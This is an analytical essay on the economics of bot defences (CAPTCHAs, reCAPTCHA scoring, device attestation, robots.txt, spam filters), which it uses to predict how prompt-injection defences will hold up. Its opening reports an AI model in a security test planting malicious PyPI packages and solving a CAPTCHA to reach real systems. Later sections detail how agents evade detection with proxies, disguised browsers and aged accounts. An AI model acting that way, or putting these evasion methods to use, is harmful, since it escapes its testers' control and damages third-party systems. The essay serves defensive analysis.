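In September 2026 Anthropic published the transcript of a security test in which a configuration error had connected its model Claude Mythos 5 to the real internet. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. The model decided to plant malicious code on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and needed an account there. The transcript is 1,022 pages long (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*), and hundreds of those pages deal with the sign-up CAPTCHA (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*).

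*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of an AI model that read a distorted-text CAPTCHA easily but struggled to pick the odd one out among several pictures. It kept going over the same images until the challenge expired. Schneier contrasts this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHAs, and concludes that it is hard to know what to believe.

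According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model learned to solve the picture puzzles, but it reasoned for more than two minutes, and the site's security token expired before it answered. Once it answered faster, it passed the check, opened the account and published three versions of the malicious package, which reached 15 real systems.

The model in the transcript was capable but too slow, and as far as the published accounts indicate, its makers hadn't specifically prepared it for that kind of puzzle. Salman and Bicakci's solver had a narrower job and finished it in 17 seconds. Time limits can exclude a model that needs two minutes, at least until models get faster, but they don't stop paid workers.

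The number of accounts an attacker needs also matters. A solver that takes hundreds of pages of reasoning to open an account is useless to a spammer who wants a million of them, but Mythos 5 needed only one account.

### How long such a gap might last

Text puzzles stopped most software until about 2014. By 2016, software was solving most of Google's image challenges. Ordered clicking seems to have gone from nearly impossible to feasible for the best models within about a year, if the two benchmarks are roughly comparable. Each new kind of puzzle has tended to work for less time than the one before, and in the simulation, small changes to an existing puzzle delayed solvers by at most a month.

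Some defences against prompt injection also depend on machines being unable to do something that people can. For example, a developer might consider an agent safe because automated attacks fail against it, even though skilled people can still break it. The image CAPTCHA suggests that such a defence will last one or two generations of models, which is now a year or two at most. A defence that still stopped new automated attackers two years after release, without updates, would be evidence against this prediction.

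Prompt injection may be better for defenders than CAPTCHAs in one respect. A CAPTCHA can't become harder than people will tolerate, so progress in AI mostly helps the attacker. Human patience doesn't limit an agent's defences in this way, and the model that reads a hostile email can improve along with the model that wrote it.

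## Bot scoring, fake accounts and verified devices

A picture puzzle can take an ordinary visitor 15 to 30 seconds, while an attacker can buy the answer for a fraction of a cent. Many sites have therefore replaced puzzles with bot scoring. Ousat and colleagues checked 350,174 popular landing pages and found at least one of four common bot defences on 35,786 of them. Of those sites, 67% used Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors silently, 25% used the older version, which can show picture grids, and 5% used Cloudflare's Turnstile. The true number of protected sites is higher, since sites usually put these defences on login and sign-up pages.

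### How a score becomes a decision

With reCAPTCHA v3, a login goes like this:

1. The page loads a script from Google, which collects signals such as cursor movements, cookies and browsing history with the site.
2. When the visitor presses the login button, the script obtains a token from Google, and the browser sends it to the site with the password.
3. The site's server passes the token to Google and gets back a score between 0.0 (very likely a bot) and 1.0 (very likely a legitimate visitor).
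4. The site compares the score with a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the owner changes it.

Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation advises against simply blocking everyone who scores badly. A site might instead ask them for a second proof of identity at login or send their comments to a moderator. This caution makes sense because a higher threshold catches more bots but also inconveniences more people. In *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Mauro Migliardi points out that people who clear their browsing data for privacy end up looking like machines.

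Turnstile returns a pass or a fail. According to Cloudflare, it runs small tests in the background, including computational puzzles, probes of the browser's features and checks for human behaviour. Visitors with doubtful results may have to tick a box. The computational puzzles slightly raise c, the attacker's cost per delivery in the profit formula, but a bot that runs a full browser can complete them.

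### Borrowed addresses and disguised browsers

Sites treat visits from data-centre network addresses as suspicious because few people browse from data centres. Attackers avoid this by using residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary users. Companies that copy websites in bulk also use these proxies. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords on other sites, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and residential proxies.

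Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, showed that a reputable IP address can help a bot get past a website's defences. They tested 12 tools, from simple download programs to AI agents, on websites they had built with different defences. One of Cloudflare's free defences let through programs that openly identified themselves as automated, apparently because the requests came from a university. The cloud-based agents Browser Use and Skyvern each used more than 30 networks, and an address-checking service linked only 1–2% of their addresses to data centres. hCaptcha, which sells an alternative to the bot filters built into firewalls, claims that those filters probably miss over 90% of requests from residential proxies.

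A site can also check browser details such as version, screen size, fonts and permissions, but disguised browsers falsify them. United Nations University describes free tools that alter dozens of signals in the browser's source code to make an automated session look human.

The false details have to be consistent with one another, which is harder than changing them one at a time. Fayolle and colleagues found that the agent Crawl4AI gave an old browser version in its requests while the browser's programming interface showed the real one. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 in its ordinary mode but failed in "stealth" mode. Browser Use also did worse in stealth mode, partly because that mode sent its traffic from data-centre addresses with poor reputations.

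The researchers then trained a classifier on the network and browser details from 1,370 visits, and it distinguished the tools from one another and from people with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy on a real site would probably be lower, because the training data included examples of every tool, the human visits came from only two machines, and nobody modified a tool after it was caught. The result is good evidence that current agents leave traces, though only weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

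A determined attacker can also use a defence's responses to learn how to evade it. Ousat and colleagues describe earlier research in which software used the reCAPTCHA v3 score as feedback and eventually evaded detection up to 99.6% of the time. The months of interaction this took count towards F, the cost of finding an attack that works.

### Which visitors get through?

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five products, each on 150 sessions split equally between simple scripts, tools that control a real browser, and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. Turnstile was in the bottom two. The top three examine behaviour as well as the device. Roundtable argues that this helps detect agents in real browsers, which still click too precisely and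 react too evenly. However, ChatGPT's agent got past reCAPTCHA v3.

The company had an interest in the result. It never measured how often the products mistook people for bots, so a product that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. The company also ran the bots with their default settings, so a determined attacker might do better.

Independent measurements also show most AI agents getting past Turnstile, but they disagree about reCAPTCHA v3:

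| Visitor | Got past reCAPTCHA v3 | Got past Turnstile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving services | 0–63% of attempts | 100% at the six services offering it | Ousat and colleagues |
| Scripted browsers | all three tools | none of three | Fayolle and colleagues |
| AI agents, ordinary mode | five of six | five of six | Fayolle and colleagues |
| AI agents with a new Google account | none of four | three of four | Ousat and colleagues |
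| AI agents with an established Google account | all four | three of four | Ousat and colleagues |

Fayolle and colleagues found reCAPTCHA v3 much easier to pass than Ousat and colleagues did. The age of the test sites may explain the difference. According to Google's documentation, scores soon after installation may differ from later ones because the system learns from a site's traffic. Ousat and colleagues had kept their pages public for more than eight months, while Fayolle's team seems to have tested newer sites. The university addresses used by Fayolle's team may also have helped.

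Ousat and colleagues provide the best evidence about what Turnstile and reCAPTCHA v3 measure. They kept each agent the same and changed only the browser it controlled. Switching to an ordinary copy of Chrome got most agents past Turnstile. But reCAPTCHA v3 still gave all four agents scores of 0.1 and rejected them, even when the browser was signed in to a new Google account. With a browser profile and account that someone had used normally for a long time, the agents got through in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, and the remaining failures were their mistakes in completing the form.

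This also explains why solving services do badly against reCAPTCHA v3. A service can generate a token on its own machines, but the token reflects the session that produced it, which often has little history. Three of the seven services returned tokens quickly but never delivered one that cleared the default threshold.

The underlying language model made little difference to the score. The researchers tried four models with two agents, 100 times each. Some combinations completed the login only 55% of the time, but every completed login scored at least 0.9. A site therefore couldn't raise its threshold enough to exclude these agents without also excluding many real customers.

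An attacker pays for an established account once and can use it repeatedly, so it adds to F but barely to c. Ousat and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA v3 adds no measurable cost per attempt when the attacker has such an account. That holds for a few hundred logins on their own test pages, but they didn't test whether an account would keep its good reputation after a hundred thousand. If Google downgraded heavily used accounts, attackers would have to keep replacing them.

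### The price of a phone-verified account

Most large platforms ask new users for a phone number and send it a one-time code. Sellers with many SIM cards receive these codes for people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

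The cheapest cost only a few cents. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* summarises the index's figures:

| Verification | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Japanese number | $5 |
| Australian number | $3 |
| US number, for WhatsApp | $3 |
| US number, for X | $0.08 |

SIM cards cost more and are more tightly regulated in Japan and Australia, which raises the price of phone numbers from those countries. The price gap between WhatsApp and X must have another cause, because the same American SIM card could receive either service's code. The researchers attribute the gap to stricter vetting by messaging apps, which is plausible, though differences in demand might also contribute.

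Even eight cents is much more than the price of a CAPTCHA answer. The spammer in the 2010 example, who needed to send 100 messages to recover the cost of an account, would need to send 8,000 at eight cents and 300,000 at $3. Those numbers are based on the revenue from old email spam, though, and are a poor guide to what a fake X account earns today.

High prices in one country don't protect a platform that accepts phone numbers from everywhere, because attackers can buy the cheapest ones. High prices do matter when an account has to look local, as it might for someone trying to sway an Australian election. That buyer may not be seeking a profit, so $3 an account may limit the size of the campaign without making it pointless.

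These prices cover only a verification, and an account with years of ordinary use presumably costs more. The index also doesn't measure how many fake accounts exist or how long they survive.

### Proving that a device is genuine

Device attestation is a cryptographic statement from a device's hardware or operating system that it is genuine and unmodified. The details vary, but a typical check works as follows:

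1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in a protected part of the phone, where ordinary software can't copy it.
2. A service sends the phone a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.
3. The protected hardware signs a statement containing that number and information about the phone's software.
4. The service, or a company such as Google acting for it, checks the signature and decides whether to trust the phone.

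According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, a successful check on Android establishes that the request comes from a genuine app, installed through Google's store, on a device that Google has certified. Copying a browser's appearance is no longer enough, because the attacker would need the secret key.

*Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a challenge in which a suspicious website visitor scans a QR code with a phone to prove that a person is present. Google says the challenge is meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable". It became available as a preview on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*.

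After scanning the code, the phone contacts Google's servers, and the visitor can then continue on the original device. According to Google's help page, the scanning device must be a recent iPhone or iPad, or an Android device with Google Play Services, the closed software that comes with certified phones.

Verifying that a phone is genuine doesn't show that its user is honest, or that the person who scanned the code is the one using the website. The workers who once typed distorted letters could scan codes instead, and an attacker could rent or buy a roomful of real phones. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly says in the *Communications of the ACM* article that a server receiving a fingerprint scan can't verify whether anyone supervised the scanning.

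Google's attestation service offers a partial defense against rented phones. It can report how active a device has been recently, and Google's guidance suggests that apps respond more strictly to devices making too many requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a used phone costs $100 and lasts 200 days. If it can verify 50 accounts a day, the hardware adds one cent to the cost of each account. A limit of five a day raises that to ten cents. Attestation therefore works best with a limit on how often each device can verify an account, but too low a limit will catch families who share a tablet.

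A more immediate weakness is that attackers can avoid the QR challenge by choosing a picture or audio puzzle, which Google's help page describes as an option for visitors who can't complete the challenge. As long as that option exists, the new check is no harder to pass than the old one. A site could treat everyone who chooses a puzzle as suspicious, but that would penalise the people who need the alternative.

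Google has also tested a webcam check that maps 21 points on a visitor's hand. James (2026) reports in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* that testers beat it with a stock photograph. Without proof that the image came from a live camera, the check is another test of appearance.

### Agents that identify themselves

Some automated visitors are welcome. A railway company may be happy for an AI agent to buy a ticket, while wanting to keep out programs that try stolen passwords. Until recently an agent could identify itself only by a label in its request, which anyone could copy. Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard that replaces the label with a signature:

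1. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory.
2. Its agent signs each request with the secret key.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature.
4. The website applies its own policy for that company's agents, perhaps letting them browse but not open accounts.

The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that the internet's main standards body set up a working group for it in early 2026, and that agent payment schemes from Visa and Mastercard build on it. Google's new platform also supports it, and since July the platform's customers have been able to see verified agents separately from suspected ones.

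A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the operator's secret key, but not that the user wanted it. If an attacker uses an email to trick an agent into sending a file to a stranger, the agent's signature on that request will still be valid. The standard also doesn't help a website judge visitors who don't sign, and attackers have no reason to. It mainly lets sites treat cooperative agents better and score other visitors more strictly.

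So far, signing doesn't guarantee better treatment. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent identified itself with signature headers, and it was the only one of the six agents that Turnstile stopped in ordinary mode. The researchers suspect that something in its headers caused the block, but they don't single out the signature.

### Who is shut out

Critics mainly object that attestation gives a few companies control over which devices people can use. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes the developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, who argue that these checks will increasingly lock out competing hardware and operating systems. They say Apple and Google wrongly present the checks as a security feature. Doctorow (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit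 as terrible* that the new phone check will let companies block people who use independent versions of Android.

Some of this is already happening with apps. *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars* (Faisal, 2026) describes people with privacy-focused versions of Android who can't use some banking, car-control and government identity apps, even though their phones are often more secure than phones that pass Google's check. If so, the check measures whether Google has approved a phone more than whether the phone is safe.

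Defenders of attestation can argue that some things are hard to do without it, such as stopping people from copying a proof of age and passing it around. The European Union's age-verification project requires keys in protected hardware for this reason. The system is also meant to let people prove they are old enough without revealing their name or exact birth date. This answers part of the privacy objection, but not the objection that a European public service would depend on American companies to approve its citizens' phones.

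People can still solve puzzles instead of passing the phone check, so reports that Google has already locked them out of websites are exaggerated. Google Cloud says its audio challenges work with major screen readers. But attackers can also use these alternatives to avoid the phone check, so Google will have to give up either some security or some access. Kushnir (2026), writing for a competing CAPTCHA company, recounts that in 2023 Google withdrew an earlier proposal for attestation in web browsers after similar criticism.

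Privacy also conflicts with the defence against rented phones. A system could hide which phone was used to verify a visitor, but then the website couldn't detect that the same phone was being used to verify thousands of accounts. Someone else, probably Apple or Google, would have to count the accounts verified with each phone.

Signed agents raise a related worry about gatekeepers. One critic quoted by Tsai objects that Cloudflare has built a list of approved agents and told developers to apply to join it. An open standard partly addresses this objection because anyone can publish a key. But a small developer's valid signature is of little use if the largest security companies don't recognise it.

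### What this predicts for injection

Tests of whether a visitor looks human worked only until attackers could imitate the signals being checked. Turnstile can still stop scripted browsers, but agents that control an ordinary browser usually get through. Proof of origin, such as a real phone number, an account with a history or a certified device, is more expensive to obtain. Attackers generally buy or rent the real thing, so these defences still cost them money even when they succeed.

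Prompt injection defences based on where a text came from should likewise last longer than those based on how it reads. Attackers will probably respond mainly by getting their instructions into sources the agent trusts, such as by taking over a colleague's email account or posting a comment on a reputable site. This prediction is wrong if attackers defeat checks of origin as quickly and easily as they defeat filters, without needing access to a trusted source.

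This prediction rests on a short history. The Cambridge index dates from December 2025, and Google's phone challenge has been in preview for less than five months. An agent also still has to read messages from strangers, so knowing where a text came from helps only if it limits what the agent may do after reading it. That limit has to be enforced outside the model, because the model may not follow a label that states the text's origin.

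## Web scraping under blocking, lawsuits and licences

Most website owners want strangers to read their pages, so they can't ask every visitor for a certified phone or an account with a long history. Web scraping means using programs to copy such pages, usually in bulk. Search engines, price-comparison sites, sellers of business contacts and the companies that train AI models all depend on it.

A site can't show a page to a reader without sending the contents to the reader's machine, and any program that receives the contents can save them. A scraper needs only one good copy, which it keeps even if the site later improves its defences. A refused request costs the scraper a fraction of a cent, and it can try again from another address.

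In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages containing unique codes on their own websites and asked AI search tools about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day.

### How much traffic is automated?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of logs from 36 websites run by their university. Bots that openly identified themselves made up 42% of the 761,956 sessions. The true share of bots was probably higher, since many scrapers pose as ordinary browsers, although the logs left out the university's own logged-in users, whose visits would have lowered it.

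*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects somewhat higher figures from security companies that sell bot defences. Imperva classed 51% of its customers' traffic as automated in 2024 and just over 53% in 2025, while Cloudflare put the figure at 57.5% in June 2026. These figures can't be joined into a single trend because Imperva counts every request and Cloudflare counts only requests for pages.

Most automated requests probably succeed. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations and found what it calls soft blocks at 7–15% of them, mostly because of bot detection. A scraper that tried to download each site in full would probably be blocked more often.

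### Asking crawlers to stay away

A site can publish a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may read. The convention dates from 1994, and it works only if operators identify their crawlers honestly and choose to follow the file's rules.

Kim and colleagues tested how many do. On one busy site, they replaced the file every two weeks with a stricter version:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
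|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 62% |
| Read only one section of the site | 31% |
| Read nothing | 26% |

The 62% overstates compliance, because many bots were already waiting that long before anyone asked them to. Compliance also varied widely between bots. When the file banned them completely, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested nothing except the file itself. Only 3% of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider complied, and only 4% of those from Applebot, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Some of the requests that broke the rules may have come from other scrapers, since any scraper can use a well-known bot's name.

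A company can also stop complying with robots.txt. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, fully obeyed the complete ban in early 2025. But in tests Chen and colleagues ran between September and November 2026, it never requested robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules may not apply because a person initiates each request.

xAI's fetcher didn't appear to request the file either. It presented itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests that the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them. Anthropic's fetcher did read the file. The file on the test sites allowed everything, so neither OpenAI nor xAI broke a rule in this experiment, but a fetcher that never reads the rules can only follow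 them by accident.

### What refusing costs the publisher

About a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million, according to *When Search Eats the Web* (2026). *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the news publishers in its sample had used robots.txt to refuse an OpenAI crawler at some point. Fewer than 10% of the top retailers had refused AI crawlers. The difference makes sense because a shop still makes a sale if an AI tool sends it a customer, but a newspaper earns nothing from a reader who gets the news from the AI's summary.

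However, *When Search Eats the Web* cites evidence that large publishers lose traffic when they block AI crawlers. A publisher that is alone in refusing access may disappear from AI answers, which can draw on a competitor's version of the same story.

Google's crawler is the hardest for websites to refuse. Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic, and they note that it uses one crawler for both search and AI features. A site that blocks the crawler to stay out of the AI features risks losing its place in the search results.

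### What does it cost to scrape a thousand pages?

Suppose a scraper copies business listings from a protected site and sells them for $5 per thousand. The cheaper of two leading services charges $1.20 per thousand to get past Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, according to Walker's trade blog post on early 2026 prices, *The CAPTCHA Solver Price War Has a Number Now*. The proxy and computing figures below are invented but plausible.

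| Cost | Assumption | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 200 kilobytes per page, at $4 per gigabyte | $0.80 |
| Solving | One Turnstile check per page | $1.20 |
| Computing | Five seconds of browser time per page, at 5 cents an hour | $0.07 |
| Total | | $2.07 |

As a check on the total, Walker says that services which bundle all of this charge about $3 per thousand successful requests.

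If 90% of attempts succeed, a thousand attempts bring in $4.50 in revenue and $2.43 in profit. To make scraping unprofitable, the site would have to more than double the scraper's costs or push its success rate below the break-even point of about 41%. If one solved check admits the scraper to 20 pages, the break-even point falls to about 19%.

Reselling the data lets a scraper tolerate still more failed attempts. A scraper that sells each listing to ten customers earns $50 per thousand listings and can break even when only 4% of attempts succeed, even if it has to pay for a check on every page. Copying the data costs almost nothing extra and raises v, the value of a success in the profit formula.

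The same defences do exclude some people. At $2.07 per thousand, a billion pages would cost about $2 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most university research groups couldn't.

### Anubis and the price of a calculation

Small sites often can't afford commercial bot protection, and some have adopted Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's computer do a calculation before the site loads. Anubis sends the browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the string and runs the combination through a hash, a standard scrambling function. It repeats this with different numbers until the result starts with four zeros. This takes about 65,000 tries on average, but the server can check the answer with a single hash. The browser then gets a pass that normally lasts a week.

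The calculation is meant to make mass crawling too expensive. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Ormandy worked out how much computing a crawler would need. A free cloud machine could compute about two million hashes a second, so it needed about a thirtieth of a second per site. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of sites running it, and calculated that six minutes of computing would give a crawler a week's access to all of them.

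The forum commenter NobodyNada points out that each pass works from only one network address, so a scraper that keeps changing addresses to avoid rate limits has to keep repeating the calculation. This hardly changes the cost. Even with a fresh calculation for every page, a thousand pages would take about half a minute of machine time, or less than a hundredth of a cent if the machine rents for a cent an hour.

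Yet Anubis blocked most scraping on the code-hosting site Codeberg for several months, according to a Codeberg report relayed by Scrappey, which sells scraping tools. By August 2025, many AI scrapers could solve Anubis's challenge. The scrapers' software probably couldn't do the calculation until someone adapted it, since the cost of computing can't explain the delay. If so, Anubis mainly raised F, the one-off cost of finding a working attack, and barely changed c, the cost of each attempt.

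Making the calculation harder would hurt readers before it hurt scrapers. To add $1 to the cost of a thousand pages at a cent per machine-hour, a site would have to require six minutes of computing for every page. A scraper can spread that work across a data centre and run it in fast, specialised code, while a person with an old phone has to wait for a browser to do it more slowly. Ormandy found that even the default setting had filled the project's forums with complaints from people with limited devices. The documentation for a version of *Anubis* also warns site owners that it will probably keep their sites out of some search engines.

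### From blocking to lawsuits

Companies that couldn't stop scrapers with technology have tried suing them, mostly in the United States and with mixed results.

LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ, a data analytics company, from scraping its members' public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the main US computer-hacking law. hiQ still lost the case, although people often cite it as a victory for scrapers. A lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent order to stop scraping LinkedIn.

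Meta also relied on its terms of use when it sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and proxy access. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the terms didn't prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case the next month. Contract claims therefore seem to work best against scrapers that have accounts and have agreed to the terms, which leaves most public pages open to logged-out scraping.

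Google tried to use copyright law against SerpApi, which sells Google's search results in machine-readable form. MediaPost's *Google Battles SerpApi Over Scraping* reports Google's estimate that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of artificial searches a day, despite SearchGuard, a defence Google launched in January 2025. Google argued that evading SearchGuard violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work.

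The court dismissed those claims in July 2026. It held that keeping scrapers away from public search results doesn't by itself amount to copyright protection (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). Google rewrote its complaint around the content it licenses from others, and the judge dismissed that version too in November.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, reports that the judge ruled Google hadn't supplied enough facts to support its claims, and stresses that the judge didn't declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. Google had until 30 November 2026 to try again, and the case would end for good if it filed nothing. Schwartz adds that Google seemed to be stopping many scrapers by other means meanwhile.

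Publishers have had no more success using the same law to enforce robots.txt. Search Engine Journal reports that in December 2025 a judge dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI because Ziff Davis hadn't plausibly shown that robots.txt effectively controls access to anything.

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that shops inside a customer's own Amazon account. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), it centred on Perplexity's decision not to have the agent identify itself as an AI. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August 2026. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win under computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking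 Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The ruling covered only a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

Lawsuits can still deter scrapers that are identifiable businesses with assets to lose. hiQ's settlement cost it as much as paying to pass more than 400 million Turnstile checks at $1.20 per thousand. An anonymous scraper in another country can mostly ignore the risk of being sued.

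### Paying to crawl

Some publishers would rather sell access to their content than fight scrapers. Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023, according to Weiss and colleagues. These agreements are reflected in robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed those of other companies.

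Smaller sites can't negotiate contracts one by one, so Cloudflare has tried to automate the process. *Introducing pay per crawl* (July 2025) announced a feature that lets a site charge AI crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, the server can answer with a "payment required" code, and Cloudflare handles the payment. Chowdhury reports that the feature has been in private testing since then.

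A fee per fetch is a poor measure of value. Chen and colleagues point out that a publisher gets paid once even if the AI service uses the stored page to answer many users. In July 2026 Cloudflare began to replace the per-fetch fee with a scheme that pays when a publisher's content appears in an answer. Conroy, writing for Cloudflare in *Making AI search smarter*, calls the new scheme an experiment. The named partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

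The cost of evasion also limits what a site can charge. Walker observes that a scraper will pay a crawl fee if the fee is less than the cost of getting past the defences, and will otherwise keep evading them. In the example above, a scraper that cared only about profit wouldn't pay much more than a fifth of a cent per page. A large AI company might pay more to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, so the fee a site can collect depends on both the law and the quality of its defences.

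Cloudflare strengthened those defences on 15 September 2026, when it began blocking training and agent crawlers by default on pages with advertising on new domains. This may give publishers more bargaining power, but Weiss and colleagues concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace publishers' lost income. Their admission carries some weight because Cloudflare profits from this market.

### An equilibrium for some

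The contest between commercial scrapers and large platforms looks fairly close to a stable equilibrium, in which neither side seems close to driving the other out. LinkedIn and Google remain profitable despite years of scraping. The platforms sue occasionally and improve their defences, but scrapers can get past common defences for a few dollars per thousand pages. This judgement is tentative because nobody publishes a long record of how many scrapes succeed or how much sites spend on stopping them.

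News publishers and AI companies haven't reached an equilibrium, because both sides still expect to gain by changing their methods. By Cloudflare's count, crawling for AI training grew from 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's fetcher apparently stopped reading robots.txt, and Cloudflare tightened its default settings and changed what its payment scheme charges for.

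Small sites are in the worst position. They have little to offer in a licensing deal, and they can't afford many lawsuits. Free tools like Anubis may give them only a few months of relief at a time from crawlers, whose traffic adds to their hosting bills.

### The expectation for injection

Scraping losses can settle at a level that sites tolerate because each success does little damage. A scraper can fail on most attempts and still profit, and a site can lose a million pages to scrapers without going out of business. An attacker who emails prompt injections to AI agents can also tolerate many failures, but a single success could ruin the victim by emptying a bank account or publishing a company's private files.

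Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's agents encounter 10,000 injections a month and one in a thousand succeeds. If each success costs $100, the company loses $1,000 a month and may accept the loss. If each costs $1 million, it loses $10 million a month. The success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, so the company can't judge whether its defences are good enough from that rate alone.

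Licensing also has no obvious equivalent in defending AI agents from manipulation. A publisher may be willing to sell what a scraper would otherwise take, but an agent's user has no reason to sell a thief access to their files.

The scraping record therefore suggests that companies will tolerate a steady rate of successful injections only where each one does limited, recoverable damage. For more dangerous tasks, they will restrict what agents can do or require human approval, even when the measured attack success rate is low. This prediction would be wrong if companies routinely let agents that read untrusted text make large, irreversible payments on their own, and accept the resulting losses for several years without tightening those permissions.

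## Email spam

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something. It's a good test of whether the bot cases make defence look harder than it is, because the roles match those in prompt injection. The spammer writes the message and can rewrite it at will, while the defender has to recognise it. Email has remained usable, and people with an account at a large provider now see little spam outside their junk folder. This is a better result for defenders than we would expect from the reasoning that explained why text CAPTCHAs held up against software, which would have had spammers winning.

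### 28 sales from 348 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) is the most detailed measurement of what spam earns. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. The orders travelled through intermediary machines, so the researchers ran eight of these themselves and changed the links in the messages. Links to Storm's online pharmacy then led to a harmless copy of the shop, where the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

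| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders, placed over 26 days, would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. That is close to the revenue in the earlier example of a spammer who pays for CAPTCHA answers.

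Spammers usually advertised someone else's shop for a commission of 40–50%, which left them about $4 per million emails. Renting a network to deliver them cost just under $80. In the profit formula, c was about 20 times pv, so a spammer who rented would have lost money on every extra message. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, at almost no cost per message. They estimated that the whole network could bring in about $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share.

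These figures come from one campaign, and the researchers warn against applying its sales rate to others. The sales count is also subject to chance, since 28 sales are compatible with a true average of about 19 to 40. But even 40 sales would have covered only a small fraction of the cost of renting.

Filters probably explain much of the shortfall. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university department, on a fairly permissive setting, let through one in 760. If filters hid 99% of the campaign's emails overall, and the recipients who didn't see them would have bought at the same rate as those who did, the spammer's share without filters would have been about $400 per million emails, five times the cost of renting. On those assumptions, filters alone lowered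 p enough to make renting unprofitable.

### Seeing the whole campaign

A spammer who makes one sale per 12 million emails has to send an enormous number of them, which gives filters plenty of evidence. Storm's software varied the text of every message, but the messages in a campaign still shared links, sending computers and patterns of wording. A provider with millions of accounts receives many of these messages and can use complaints from the first recipients to protect the rest. Central filtering therefore limits N, the number of deliveries, as well as p. Someone judging a single message alone would have much less evidence.

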